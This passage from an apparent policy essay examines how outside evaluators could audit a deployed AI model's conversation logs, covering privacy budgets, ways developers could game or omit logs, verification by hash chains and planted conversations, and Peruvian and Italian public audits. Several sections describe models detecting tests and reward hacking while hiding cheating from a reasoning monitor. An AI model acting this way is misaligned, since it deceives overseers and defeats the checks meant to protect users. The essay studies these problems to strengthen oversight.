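The method can't establish what happened in a single incident. Suppose a child falls ill and the evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant gave the parent a dangerous dose in their only conversation that day. No count the method returns can raise that estimate above about 52.5 per cent. Better engineering couldn't fix this, because the method is designed to hide whether any one parent is in the count.

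Repeated queries weaken the protection because averaging the answers cancels out the noise. The values of ε add up, so the developer has to limit the total, known as a privacy budget. For a parent who uses the assistant every day, thirty daily counts at ε = 0.5 add up to 15. Since e^15 is more than 3 million, the guarantee then provides very little protection. To keep the monthly total at 0.5, each daily count could use an ε of only 1/60. The noise would then range up to 900 in either direction, which would hide the jump from 200 to 600.

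Weekly counts work much better. Each of the four gets a privacy budget of 0.125, and if the limit of 5 conversations applies per week, the noise stays within about 120. The true figures would be about 1,400 before the update and 4,200 after it (somewhat less if some parents go over the limit). Strong privacy therefore favours infrequent counts over live ones. A developer could use most of the month's budget in the week after a major update and publish little the rest of the month.

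The limit on each user's contribution also hides most of a very active user's attempts. If one account tries 1,000 times to get help with a cyberattack, the count includes only 5. Differential privacy is a poor tool for finding a few very active abusers, but developers already look for those themselves.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already lets outside researchers request private data from large online platforms and search engines. It covers those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern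 "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections, or what the company does about them.

If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The data may stay in a secure environment that the researchers visit or log in to. This process addresses several of the problems above because a regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies and what they need.

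The Article 40 process is slow, however. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give the regulator 80 working days to decide on an application. Article 40 mentions real-time access, but only for data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts.

Even public data has been hard for researchers to get. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures to get it. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies have better reasons to resist sharing private conversations, so arguments over those will probably take longer. It is still unclear how well the route for vetted researchers works in practice.

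A designation of ChatGPT's search feature, for instance, wouldn't necessarily cover every ChatGPT conversation, let alone an assistant that a pharmacy built on the API. The independence rule might also exclude a consulting firm that the developer pays. Still, the vetting procedure would be a useful template for vetting evaluators of AI, even where the law doesn't apply.

### What each form of access exposes

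The three forms of access differ most in what would happen if the evaluator made a mistake or someone broke into its systems.

| Form | What the evaluator's staff can read | What a leak could expose | What privacy protection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary access | Counts and topic summaries | Totals, and perhaps a revealing detail in a summary | Rare failures and individual cases |
| Query access | Approved results | Those results and the evaluator's own programs | Surprises, and some secrecy about its methods |
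| Stream access | Conversations | Every conversation the evaluator has kept | Whatever details the developer removes |

An evaluator who kept a 1 per cent stream of the medicine conversations for 30 days would hold 600,000 of them. Reading the stream on the developer's premises, without copying anything out, would greatly reduce the chance of a leak, but it wouldn't help a parent who minds a stranger reading about their child.

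Written summaries can expose people without naming them. For example, a topic summary about "a mayor seeking treatment for alcoholism" may be enough to identify the mayor. This is a good reason for the hand checks that slowed down Anthropic's pilot. A live feed of numbers could do without hand checks if differential privacy protected it, but a live feed of summaries would need an automatic check that the developer trusted.

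Query access seems the best compromise for most purposes, with a narrow exception that lets evaluators read some conversations. If a query finds 600 dangerous doses in a day, the evaluator could ask to see 50 of those conversations, on site and with identifying details removed. Fifty is enough to notice that many parents had typed the weight in pounds, and far fewer than the 20,000 a day a stream would deliver. A record of who opened each conversation would discourage browsing. The evaluator would also need to read a small random sample now and then to find failures that nobody had thought to query for.

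### Could volunteers replace the logs?

Evaluators could instead ask people for their conversations, and a critic might say this makes these privacy measures unnecessary. Users who agree would know who was reading and why. Evaluators also wouldn't have to depend on the developer for permission, since the GDPR entitles people in the EU to a copy of their personal data, which they can pass on. WildChat shows that many people will agree if they get something in return.

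Users can consent to share their own words, but their conversations can also contain other people's private information. An office worker who donates a chat about a colleague's illness, for example, can't consent for the colleague.

The bigger weakness is selection bias, because people who donate their conversations differ from those who don't. Suppose that after the faulty update, 1.8 million of the day's medicine conversations are routine questions, and 120 of them contain dangerous doses. The other 200,000 come from parents of children who are already ill, and 480 of those contain dangerous doses. The true rate is 600 in 2 million, or 3 in 10,000. If people donate 5 per cent of the routine conversations but only 1 per cent of the others, the evaluator receives 92,000 conversations with about 11 dangerous doses, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000.

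The donations could still reveal that the rate had tripled, as long as the same kinds of people kept donating. Combining donations with summary access would also let the evaluator correct the overall rate. If the developer published how many conversations of each kind took place, the evaluator could give the donated conversations from parents of ill children five times as much weight. But this correction assumes that parents who donate resemble the other parents in their group, and someone who deleted an embarrassing or frightening conversation won't donate it.

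People who misuse a model are very unlikely to donate the conversations that show it. Most business traffic would also be missing, since employees often can't share their employer's data. People who agree to donate before a conversation may write more carefully because they know someone will read it. Donated conversations are probably good enough for studying common, innocent uses of a chatbot, such as homework or everyday medical questions, but they can't replace logs for studying abuse or the work of AI agents inside companies.

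## Could a developer game a live feed?

A developer could game a live feed, and some of the methods would be hard for an outsider to detect. The developer can't prepare for a live feed as it can for a test, because ordinary users supply the questions. But the evaluator doesn't otherwise know what those users asked, so it may not notice if the developer withholds some conversations. No AI developer is publicly known to have provided such a feed yet, so the best evidence about gaming comes from car makers, air pollution monitors and an archive of advertisements.

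### Cheating on a test

The simplest way for a developer to game a benchmark is to train a model on its published questions, or on close imitations of them, until the model's score rises without much improvement elsewhere. A company that runs a model for paying customers can also treat test questions differently from other prompts. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest provider might do this. The provider's software compares each incoming prompt with known benchmark questions, sends any match to the advertised model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. It could also use the cheaper model less when someone repeats the same prompt many times, since that suggests an audit.

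Volkswagen did something similar with cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. An AI model that detects tests could produce the same effect without anyone at the company intending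 it.

A developer can also submit one version of a model and release another. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that when the official version came out, users noticed that it lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version and changed its rules.

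Meta had at least labelled the entry as experimental. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the team had "fudged" its published results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. It also reports that LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

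Another weakness of scheduled checks is that everyone knows when they will happen. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure the air only once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. The gap was wider when a city was at risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate temporary reductions. A developer expecting an audit could similarly tighten its safety filters for a week. Under continuous monitoring, it would have to keep them tight.

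### Cheating on a feed

People can switch off a continuous monitor, however. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that an air monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general found that soot levels were about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were offline, and 9 per cent higher when monitors that sample every third day were offline. Some of these gaps may be innocent, since smoke or extreme heat can make the air worse and also stop a machine, but in either case the official record understates the pollution.

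An AI developer could do the equivalent by dropping conversations before they reach the log, perhaps with a filter that supposedly removes spam or damaged records. It could also agree to a narrow definition of what the log covers. If the contract covers only "completed consumer conversations", the developer can leave out a chat abandoned by a frustrated user, an agent's work session and everything from the pharmacy's assistant without breaking the contract. A narrow definition needn't be dishonest, since a developer may have no right to share its business customers' data. Anthropic and OpenAI both left API traffic out of the studies described earlier.

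A developer could also keep risky use out of view by offering zero data retention to the customers whose conversations would look worst. Brundage and colleagues list other deployments that an audit of a well-behaved public product would miss, including preview versions for business partners, versions trained for a single customer, models running in a customer's own data centre, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. So besides the logged traffic, an evaluator needs to know the developer's total traffic volume. If the logged share falls from 70 to 50 per cent in a few months, the evaluator can at least ask the developer why.

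A company that knows what an overseer searches for can remove only the material those searches would find. Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of the ads on its platforms. In Japan, where officials were considering stricter checks on advertisers, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, a Reuters investigation published by Interaksyon, quotes internal documents that describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, Meta's searches were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort.

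Japan didn't impose the checks, and Meta went on to use the method elsewhere, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Meta denies that this was for show and says the removals were genuine enforcement. That claim has some merit, because the staff deleted the advertisements from Meta's platforms as well as from the archive. But a regulator repeating those searches would have formed much too favourable an impression of the other advertisements. The episode matters for query access because a developer that approves the evaluator's programs has the same kind of knowledge about what will be checked.

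Training can also make a live feed misleading. Suppose the evaluator's program counts the pharmacy assistant's doses that don't match a reference table, and the developer trains the next version to lower that count. The model might learn to give the right dose, or it might learn to replace milligrams with phrases the program can't read, such as "a spoonful and a half". In the second case, the count could fall from 600 a day to 60 even though just as many parents got a wrong dose.

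This can happen without anyone at the developer intending it. In an experiment published in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. An evaluator can guard against the problem by keeping some measures secret, changing graders from time to time and reading a few randomly chosen conversations in full. In the pharmacy's case, a sudden drop in the number of doses the program could read would also be a clue.

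### Catching a substituted response

A dishonest developer could also show the evaluator the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect this, using 1,500 small classifiers that each take five numbers and answer yes or no. For half of the responses, the researchers found a second input, as close as possible to the real one, to which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They reported that answer as the response to the real input. A neural network acting as the auditor saw the real input and the reported response, and had to decide whether the response was honest.

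The researchers varied three things:

- **Model access.** The auditor saw only the yes or no, or also the raw score behind it, or also one, two or all three of the classifier's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations).
- **Data.** The auditor trained on between 1 and 1,400 queries to each of about 1,050 classifiers.
- **Computing power.** The auditor's network had between 500 and 100,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

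They ran each combination 64 times, tested the auditor on classifiers it hadn't seen, and scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 again means chance.

With access only to the classifier's yes-or-no answer, the auditor scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With full access, the score averaged roughly 0.69 across all amounts of data and computing power, which is much better than guessing but too weak to prove wrongdoing from a single response. More queries helped mainly when the auditor had access to the classifier's internals, with little benefit beyond about 100. Making the auditor larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

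Queries were a poor replacement for access because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. To spot a false answer, the auditor would have to know the classifier well enough to predict the true one. The hidden layers still contain some information about the input, and faking consistent calculations across several layers would be harder for a developer than flipping an answer. Even limited access can expose careless cheating, though. When the researchers dropped the requirement of similar confidence and used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score revealed the substitution almost every time.

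The experiment may understate how useful queries are. The auditor used its queries to practise on other classifiers, then judged each response from a new classifier in isolation. A real evaluator could ask one model hundreds of related questions and look for inconsistent answers. A chatbot's reply also contains far more information than a yes or no.

In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. More data made up for much of the missing access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer scored 0.92. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and access to a hidden layer scored 0.98. But the average score of auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on.

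Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs. But a text-only log is still a record of outputs, so it may share the weakness they found, even if it contains millions of conversations.

### Proving which model produced a response

A developer could also fill the log with responses from a well-behaved model while a different one served the public. Evaluators may not be able to detect this from the text alone. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The software was right about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because it can usually give only its family name and its maker.

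Statistical tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect a provider that sent 10 per cent of requests to a different model, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. The test also stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 plain honest services checked. However, the auditor has to score the responses on their own computer. That is practical for models that anyone can download, but an evaluator of Claude or GPT would probably need a reference copy from the developer.

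An evaluator with access to the model inside the developer's secure environment can pick random responses from the log and rerun their prompts. Even the same model won't always give identical text, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) cites a trial in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. Its own method fixes the seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. This leaves a dishonest provider almost no room to alter a response undetected, and the evaluator can verify the whole system from a modest random sample. For this to work, the developer would have to keep every old version of its model usable, which was not done for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

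Cryptography could make the rerun unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular model produced a response without revealing the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that existing methods force a choice between privacy, scale and efficient checking, and proposes a less demanding method based on commitments. A commitment is a short code that the developer publishes for each stage of the calculation and can't later match to different numbers. *VeriLLM* (2025), designed for networks in which strangers run models for one another, adds a useful rule that whoever runs the model must publish the commitments before learning which parts the checker wants to see. Cai and colleagues prefer secure hardware as a cheaper option, though it depends on developers choosing to install it.

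These methods can show that the stated model wrote the responses in the log, but not that the log contains all of the model's responses.

### Why a hash chain can't prove completeness

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose storing records in a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same code. Each new record's hash also covers the hash before it:

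new hash = H(new record, previous hash)

If someone changes a word in a log record, that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An auditor can recompute the chain of hashes and find the first mismatch.

The developer could still alter an old log and recompute every later hash, or cut off the end of the chain. Both can be detected if the developer regularly sends the latest hash, say every hour, to an independent service that records when it arrived. An altered or shortened chain would no longer match the hashes the service holds. The service can't recover the text of the conversations from the hashes.

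Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version that records hashes of requests and responses, so the chain need not hold private text. They describe a log that passes the check as complete "relative to the stored log". A developer that enters only 1.9 million of a day's 2 million conversations will therefore still pass. The chain protects a record once it is entered, but can't reveal a conversation that was left out or a record that was false from the start. Frequent timestamps give the developer less time to choose what to omit, but an automatic filter can do this in a fraction of a second.

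### Sixty planted conversations

To test for missing conversations, an evaluator needs to know of some that should be in the log. The Hugging Face investigators happened to have a separate record, the agents' message board, to compare with OpenAI's transcripts. An evaluator can create such a record by talking to the model from ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which accounts they are, and later checking whether those conversations appear in the log.

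Suppose the developer drops 5 per cent of traffic at random. Each planted conversation has a 95 per cent chance of appearing, so the chance that all 60 appear is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or about 5 per cent. The evaluator therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. As with rare failures, a smaller share takes a larger sample to detect with the same confidence: about 300 planted conversations for 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. The evaluator has to be able to search the whole log for this. A stream of 1 per cent of conversations would contain only one or two of 100 planted ones even if the developer were perfectly honest.

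One missing conversation doesn't prove dishonesty. If technical faults lose 1 record in 1,000, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of the 60 planted conversations will be missing. The evaluator should ask what happened and plant some more.

The calculation depends on the developer dropping each conversation independently and without regard to its content, which a developer with something to hide would have no reason to do.

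| What the developer leaves out | Chance that all 60 planted conversations appear |
|---|---|
| 5% of conversations, at random | 5% |
| 1% of conversations, at random | 55% |
| 5% of accounts, when one account sent all 60 | 95% |
| Everything its classifier rates as dangerous, when it rates all 60 as harmless | 100% |
| Everything its classifier rates as dangerous, when it rates 6 of the 60 as dangerous | 0% |

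The evaluator can deal with the problem in the third row by using 60 accounts. The fourth row is harder, because the log can lack every conversation that matters and still pass. The evaluator has to plant conversations that the developer would want to hide, since more harmless ones wouldn't help. In the pharmacy's case, the evaluator could pose as parents who give a child's weight in pounds. If one in ten of those conversations produces a dangerous dose, about six of the 60 will, and a developer that hides dangerous doses would have to leave some of the planted conversations out of the log. But the evaluator must already suspect that pounds cause trouble. If the developer hid a failure that nobody outside had thought of, this check would probably miss it.

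The accounts also have to look real. A developer might recognise a batch of new accounts with no history and similar payment details, and log those accounts faithfully while omitting others. Evaluators would do better to recruit existing users, including some business customers. Conversations that imitate abuse might break the developer's terms of use and get accounts suspended, so evaluators would need advance permission for the method, though not for each account. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing of this kind.

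### Computing records and staff

Evaluators can't plant conversations in systems that outsiders aren't allowed to use. For these systems, Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means checking that the company's known activities explain all the computing power it uses. If the logged conversations and declared projects account for only 80 per cent, the company may have a model or a customer the evaluator doesn't know about. They warn that this is technically difficult, and that less thorough audits will have to take a company's figures on trust. Compute accounting would also miss small omissions. Leaving out 600 conversations with dangerous doses from a log of 2 million would change the total by 0.03 per cent.

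Employees may be the best source of information about omissions of that size, since somebody has to write and maintain the filter. Reuters learned what Meta had done in Japan from internal documents. The Ad Library alone would have shown only fewer fraudulent advertisements. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels through which staff can report to auditors, and rewards for those who reveal concealment. They also think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. OpenAI's limits on Apollo Research's contact with employees make it harder for staff to report to auditors.

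A false feed is probably riskier for a developer than a rigged test. A few people can prepare a special version of a model for one benchmark, but a filter on live traffic has to keep working through every software change, and more employees will come across it over time. That offers some protection, but a deception can still last for years. Volkswagen put emissions-cheating software in cars from the 2009 model year, and the public didn't find out until 2015.

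## What happened when governments audited public spending as it was spent?

Peru and Italy have sent auditors into large public projects while the work was still going on. The auditors found some serious problems early, and officials corrected some of them. But Peru's programme grew until officials complained that answering auditors took up much of their time. In Italy, parliament removed the most important spending from the programme eight weeks after the auditors' harshest findings. There is still no convincing evidence that the projects turned out better.

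### Before, during and after the spending

Suppose a health ministry is building a hospital. In a pre-audit, the auditor reviews the contract before it takes effect, and in some countries can block it. In a post-audit, the auditor checks the accounts after the hospital opens. In a concurrent audit, the auditor checks the project during construction. A concurrent auditor usually can't stop the project, but can warn the ministry that it is late or over budget while there is still time to act. Unlike the automated auditing of company accounts, concurrent auditing of public spending normally means people checking selected projects at intervals.

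The argument about when to audit goes back at least to *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a statement of principles from INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices. INTOSAI says that a pre-audit, done before the fact, can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility. It says that a post-audit, done after the fact, makes it clearer who is to blame and may lead to compensation or prevent a recurrence.

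When an auditor approves a contract before an official signs it, it becomes less clear who is responsible, because the official can later blame the auditor. The Declaration makes this point about pre-audits, but concurrent audits have a similar problem, since an auditor who saw a fault and didn't object may share the blame. INTOSAI's later standards accept real-time audits, though some countries forbid auditors to interfere in decisions that officials are still making.

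### Peru: from 224 checks a year to 16,000

Peru's comptroller, the national audit office, used to examine projects mostly after they had ended. In 2017 it began testing concurrent control, or auditing projects while they are under way, on rebuilding work after a coastal El Niño. It used the method again for the 2019 Pan American Games.

According to *Control Concurrente en la Inversión Pública* (Cruzado, León and colleagues, 2026), auditors pick milestones in a project and have up to two working days to plan a check of each one and five to carry it out. The public body running the project then has 45 days to correct any problems they report. For example, the Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de Hito de Control N° 8522-2025-CG/GRAR-SCC* (2025) covers the signing of a contract, the fourth milestone in a project to improve tourist services at a castle in Mollendo.

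The funding is unusual in that a 2021 law required public bodies to pay the comptroller up to 2 per cent of the cost of each project above 10 million soles (roughly $3 million). Congress later lowered the threshold to 5 million soles and cut the rate to 0.6 per cent. The levy gave the comptroller an income that didn't depend on yearly negotiations with politicians it might be auditing, and the comptroller hired many more auditors. They completed 224 concurrent checks in 2018, 8,135 in 2023 and more than 16,000 in 2024.

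Officials told Cruzado and colleagues that the warnings often came after the milestone had passed, when corrections would cause delays or add costs. They also said that many auditors had little experience of public works and reported minor rule violations that posed no real risk. Some thought the comptroller was issuing more reports to look productive. In some regional and local bodies, up to a third of the technical staff spent their time answering the auditors, which left fewer to supervise construction.

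These officials were being audited, so they may have exaggerated. But many reports went unanswered, partly because public bodies faced no immediate penalty for ignoring them. It is unclear what share of the warnings led to a correction.

The comptroller's own evidence is more favourable. It estimated in 2024 that concurrent control had raised projects' financial progress (the share of a project's current budget that has been spent) by 29.2 percentage points. Cruzado and colleagues tested this by matching 3,863 projects that had at least one concurrent report with similar projects drawn from 67,382 that had none.

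| Level of government | Projects with a concurrent report | Average cost with a report (million soles) | Average cost without one (million soles) | Estimated gain in financial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1,156 | 171 | 32.3 | about 5 points |
| Regional | 883 | 59.6 | 16.7 | about 7 points |
| Local | 1,824 | 14.3 | 3.5 | about 34 points |

Audited projects above 10.5 million soles had also risen more in cost since their approval than similar unaudited projects. This may be because responding to auditors costs money, or because auditors chose projects that were already in trouble. Audited projects were also much larger on average, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the data. Cruzado and colleagues therefore say they can't establish that the audits caused either result. Financial progress is also a poor measure of success, because a town can spend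 its whole budget on a badly built road.

They recommend keeping concurrent control for complex projects, separating minor faults from serious risks before issuing a report, and meeting regularly with the audited bodies. They oppose ending the levy and think doing so could reduce the programme to about 200 checks a year.

According to Semana Económica's *El ajuste de la Contraloría* (2025), the comptroller could not sustain a programme that needed so many resources and was already turning to "preventive control". The Contraloría General de la República's *Control preventivo contribuirá a reactivar 200 obras* describes this as bringing officials together to restart 200 stalled works worth more than 12.77 billion soles. That may be useful, but an auditor who helps restart a project will find it harder to criticise it later.

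### Italy: eight weeks from a finding to a new law

Italy's Court of Auditors, the Corte dei conti, audits public bodies and tries officials accused of wasting public money. A 2009 law allowed it to examine state spending in progress, but the Court hardly used the power. In 2020 the government revived these audits, known as concurrent control, to speed up economic recovery projects, and the Court set up a panel of magistrates to run them.

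The panel checked timetables and intermediate targets about every three months. It questioned ministries, visited sites and made recommendations, which the ministries could reject. If it found serious delays or irregularities, it could refer the case to the ministry concerned, which decided whether to hold its managers responsible.

The panel mainly examined Italy's recovery plan, which the EU was funding with grants and loans after the pandemic. Corte dei conti's *Relazione sull'esito del controllo concomitante sui principali piani, programmi e progetti* (2024) reports that for the first half of 2023 the panel planned to examine investments worth about €54 billion, out of €222 billion in the plan and a related national fund.

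On 26 April 2023 the panel reported that a scheme for hydrogen filling stations had missed its target, partly because officials had failed to advertise it in the EU's official journal. It called this a serious irregularity and made its first referral. It also criticised another part of the plan that day for missing a deadline.

On 31 May the news agency ANSA reported that the government had proposed an amendment removing all recovery-plan spending from concurrent control. The amendment also extended for a year a rule that shielded officials from some claims for wasting public money. It became law in June, and the panel had to drop all its work on the plan.

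The government argued that the panel was duplicating European checks. Some also argued that only the European Commission should judge whether Italy had met the plan's targets. Legal scholars partly supported the government, because the 2020 law didn't mention the recovery plan and the panel sometimes addressed ministers in the tone of a court.

The Court's president answered the government's reasons before the Chamber of Deputies, according to Domani's *L'eliminazione del controllo concomitante sotto il faro della Commissione europea*. The newspaper pointed out that the European checks were narrower than the Court's, and questioned whether Italy could still guarantee the effective control system the EU required. Grieco (2023) examined what the change might mean for Italy's agreements with the EU. The panel issued more than 100 decisions in its first three years and made only that one referral,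 so it is hard to argue that it was out to punish officials.

The Court can still audit the recovery plan in slower ways. It reports to parliament at least every six months. Corte dei conti's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del Piano nazionale di ripresa e resilienza* (2026), for instance, describes the plan's status as of 31 March and reached parliament on 29 May.

Concurrent control also continues outside the plan. Corte dei conti's *Relazione sull'esito del controllo concomitante sui principali piani, programmi e progetti* (2026) covers 40 programmes worth €153 billion over their lifetimes, including the proposed bridge to Sicily. The panel issued 73 decisions in 2025. Of these, 25 made recommendations and 32 only described a programme's progress. Fifteen dealt with corrections that the responsible bodies had begun or completed, and two of those fifteen also made new recommendations.

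This remaining work may not last in its present form. A law of January 2026 requires the government to rewrite the rules so that concurrent control happens at the request of parliament, the government or the body concerned, and to limit what the Court may publish. The panel objected that parliament and the government could already request an audit but had not done so once in its first three years. A body hiding a problem is even less likely to request one.

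The same law, *Legge 07 gennaio 2026 n. 1* (2026), expands pre-audits by letting regions and local authorities arrange for the Court to review their large recovery-plan contracts in advance. If the Court doesn't complete a pre-audit within 30 days, the official is protected from liability for gross negligence. The aim is to end the "fear of signing", which leads officials to put off decisions in case the Court later makes them pay. Parliament has deliberately blurred responsibility in the way INTOSAI warned about.

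Sucameli (2026), a member of the Court, describes the law as one of a series of reforms that have reduced the Court's independence. Feleppa's *Corte dei Conti, i magistrati frenano la riforma* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the association of the Court's magistrates asked the government to delay a decree carrying out the reform, and il Giornale's *Corte dei Conti, le toghe sfidano il governo* (2026) reports that they were ready to strike. Their dispute concerns the Court's whole organisation, of which concurrent control is a small part. In November the regions failed to agree on the decree and it went back to the cabinet, according to NT+ Enti Locali & PA's *Corte conti, salta l'intesa con le Regioni sulla riforma*. It is unclear when new rules for concurrent control will take effect.

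### What the experiments tested

Neither country chose projects at random, so the effect of the audits is hard to separate from the way auditors picked their cases. Two well-known studies avoid this problem.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In a randomly chosen group, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent and told the villagers before construction began. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared this with what the village said it had spent. Guaranteeing an audit cut missing spending from roughly 28 per cent to 20 per cent. Officials in those villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some of them may have replaced theft with favouritism.

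In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. They compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent, a much smaller proportional fall than the nearly 30 per cent in Olken's study. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the effect to officials' fear of prosecution and other consequences apart from losing votes.

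Both studies tested whether audits deter people, not whether an audit works better during a project than after it. To test that, an experimenter would have to audit every project and vary only the date. For model traffic, this evidence supports ensuring that someone outside the company will check, which an evaluator could do with either monthly samples or a live feed.

### Warnings and deterrence for a deployed model

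The case for early warning is stronger for a model than for a hospital, because harm from a model can build up much faster. The faulty update in the pharmacy example adds 400 dangerous doses a day. If the developer had 45 days to respond, as Peruvian public bodies do, the model could give 18,000 extra dangerous doses before the deadline. An early warning is therefore of little use unless the developer responds quickly.

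An evaluator could also repeat Peru's mistake of sending more warnings than anyone can answer, since a classifier monitoring live traffic can produce thousands of false alarms a day. A few well-checked warnings would probably do more good, and it would be better to judge the evaluator by the faults the developer corrects than by the number of warnings it sends.

Deterrence carries over only in part, because it works by changing people's choices. A manager tempted to rush out an update may be more careful if outsiders will soon see the results, but the prospect of an audit won't stop a model from misreading pounds as kilograms. A developer might also move its risky activity to where the evaluator isn't looking, as some of the Indonesian officials may have done.

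### Who is to blame if the evaluator was watching?

Suppose an evaluator with a live stream fails to notice the wrong doses for two weeks and a child falls ill. The developer could say that the evaluator saw the same conversations and raised no objection, even if the evaluator received only 1 per cent of them. Parents might trust the assistant more because they had heard outsiders were monitoring it. The developer might also cut back its own checks, so that each side was relying on the other.

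The contract could reduce this risk by stating that the evaluator's silence doesn't count as approval and by requiring a record of what the evaluator could see and when. Another safeguard comes from the Italian debate, where some lawyers argue that auditors should report departures from a project's own targets and leave the remedy to the ministry. I think a model's evaluator should go a little further. If it discovers that the model confuses pounds with kilograms, it should say so, but it shouldn't write the new system prompt, because the evaluator would then have to judge its own work.

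Shared responsibility can also help the people trying to prevent harm. Cruzado and colleagues note that an auditor's warning can protect an honest official under pressure from politicians or contractors. A developer's safety staff could similarly use an outside evaluator's warning when they want to delay a launch.

### How easily could a developer end the arrangement?

Public auditors have a legal status that AI evaluators lack. Peru's constitution, for instance, makes the comptroller autonomous and empowers it to supervise public spending (Contraloría General de la República, *Resolución de Contraloría 220-2025-CG*, 2025), whereas an AI evaluator usually has only a contract with the company it is examining.

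The constitutions of Peru and Italy protected the audit offices better than they protected the offices' concurrent audits. Peru's Congress cut the rate of the levy by 70 per cent, and Italy's parliament removed the recovery plan from concurrent control but left the Court its half-yearly reports. A developer could do something similar without a law or a public debate. After an embarrassing finding, it could let the live access lapse, keep a yearly report, and still say that independent evaluation was continuing. The evaluator could discourage this by publishing the terms of its access at the start and announcing any later reduction.

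### Counting money and counting harm

A public auditor can compare a project with its budget and timetable, and missing money is a definite amount, though Olken needed engineers to dig up pieces of road to estimate it. A count of wrong doses doesn't measure injuries, and the harm a model does by flattering someone or encouraging them to depend on it is even harder to measure.

An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by comparing a developer's replay forecasts with the actual failure rates, since that doesn't require judging how much harm each failure did. But the figures that are easiest to collect may be poor measures of safety. Peru's comptroller measured a project's success by how much of its budget had been spent, and a developer could similarly report how many safety flags its staff had closed.

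## What has continuous auditing achieved in finance?

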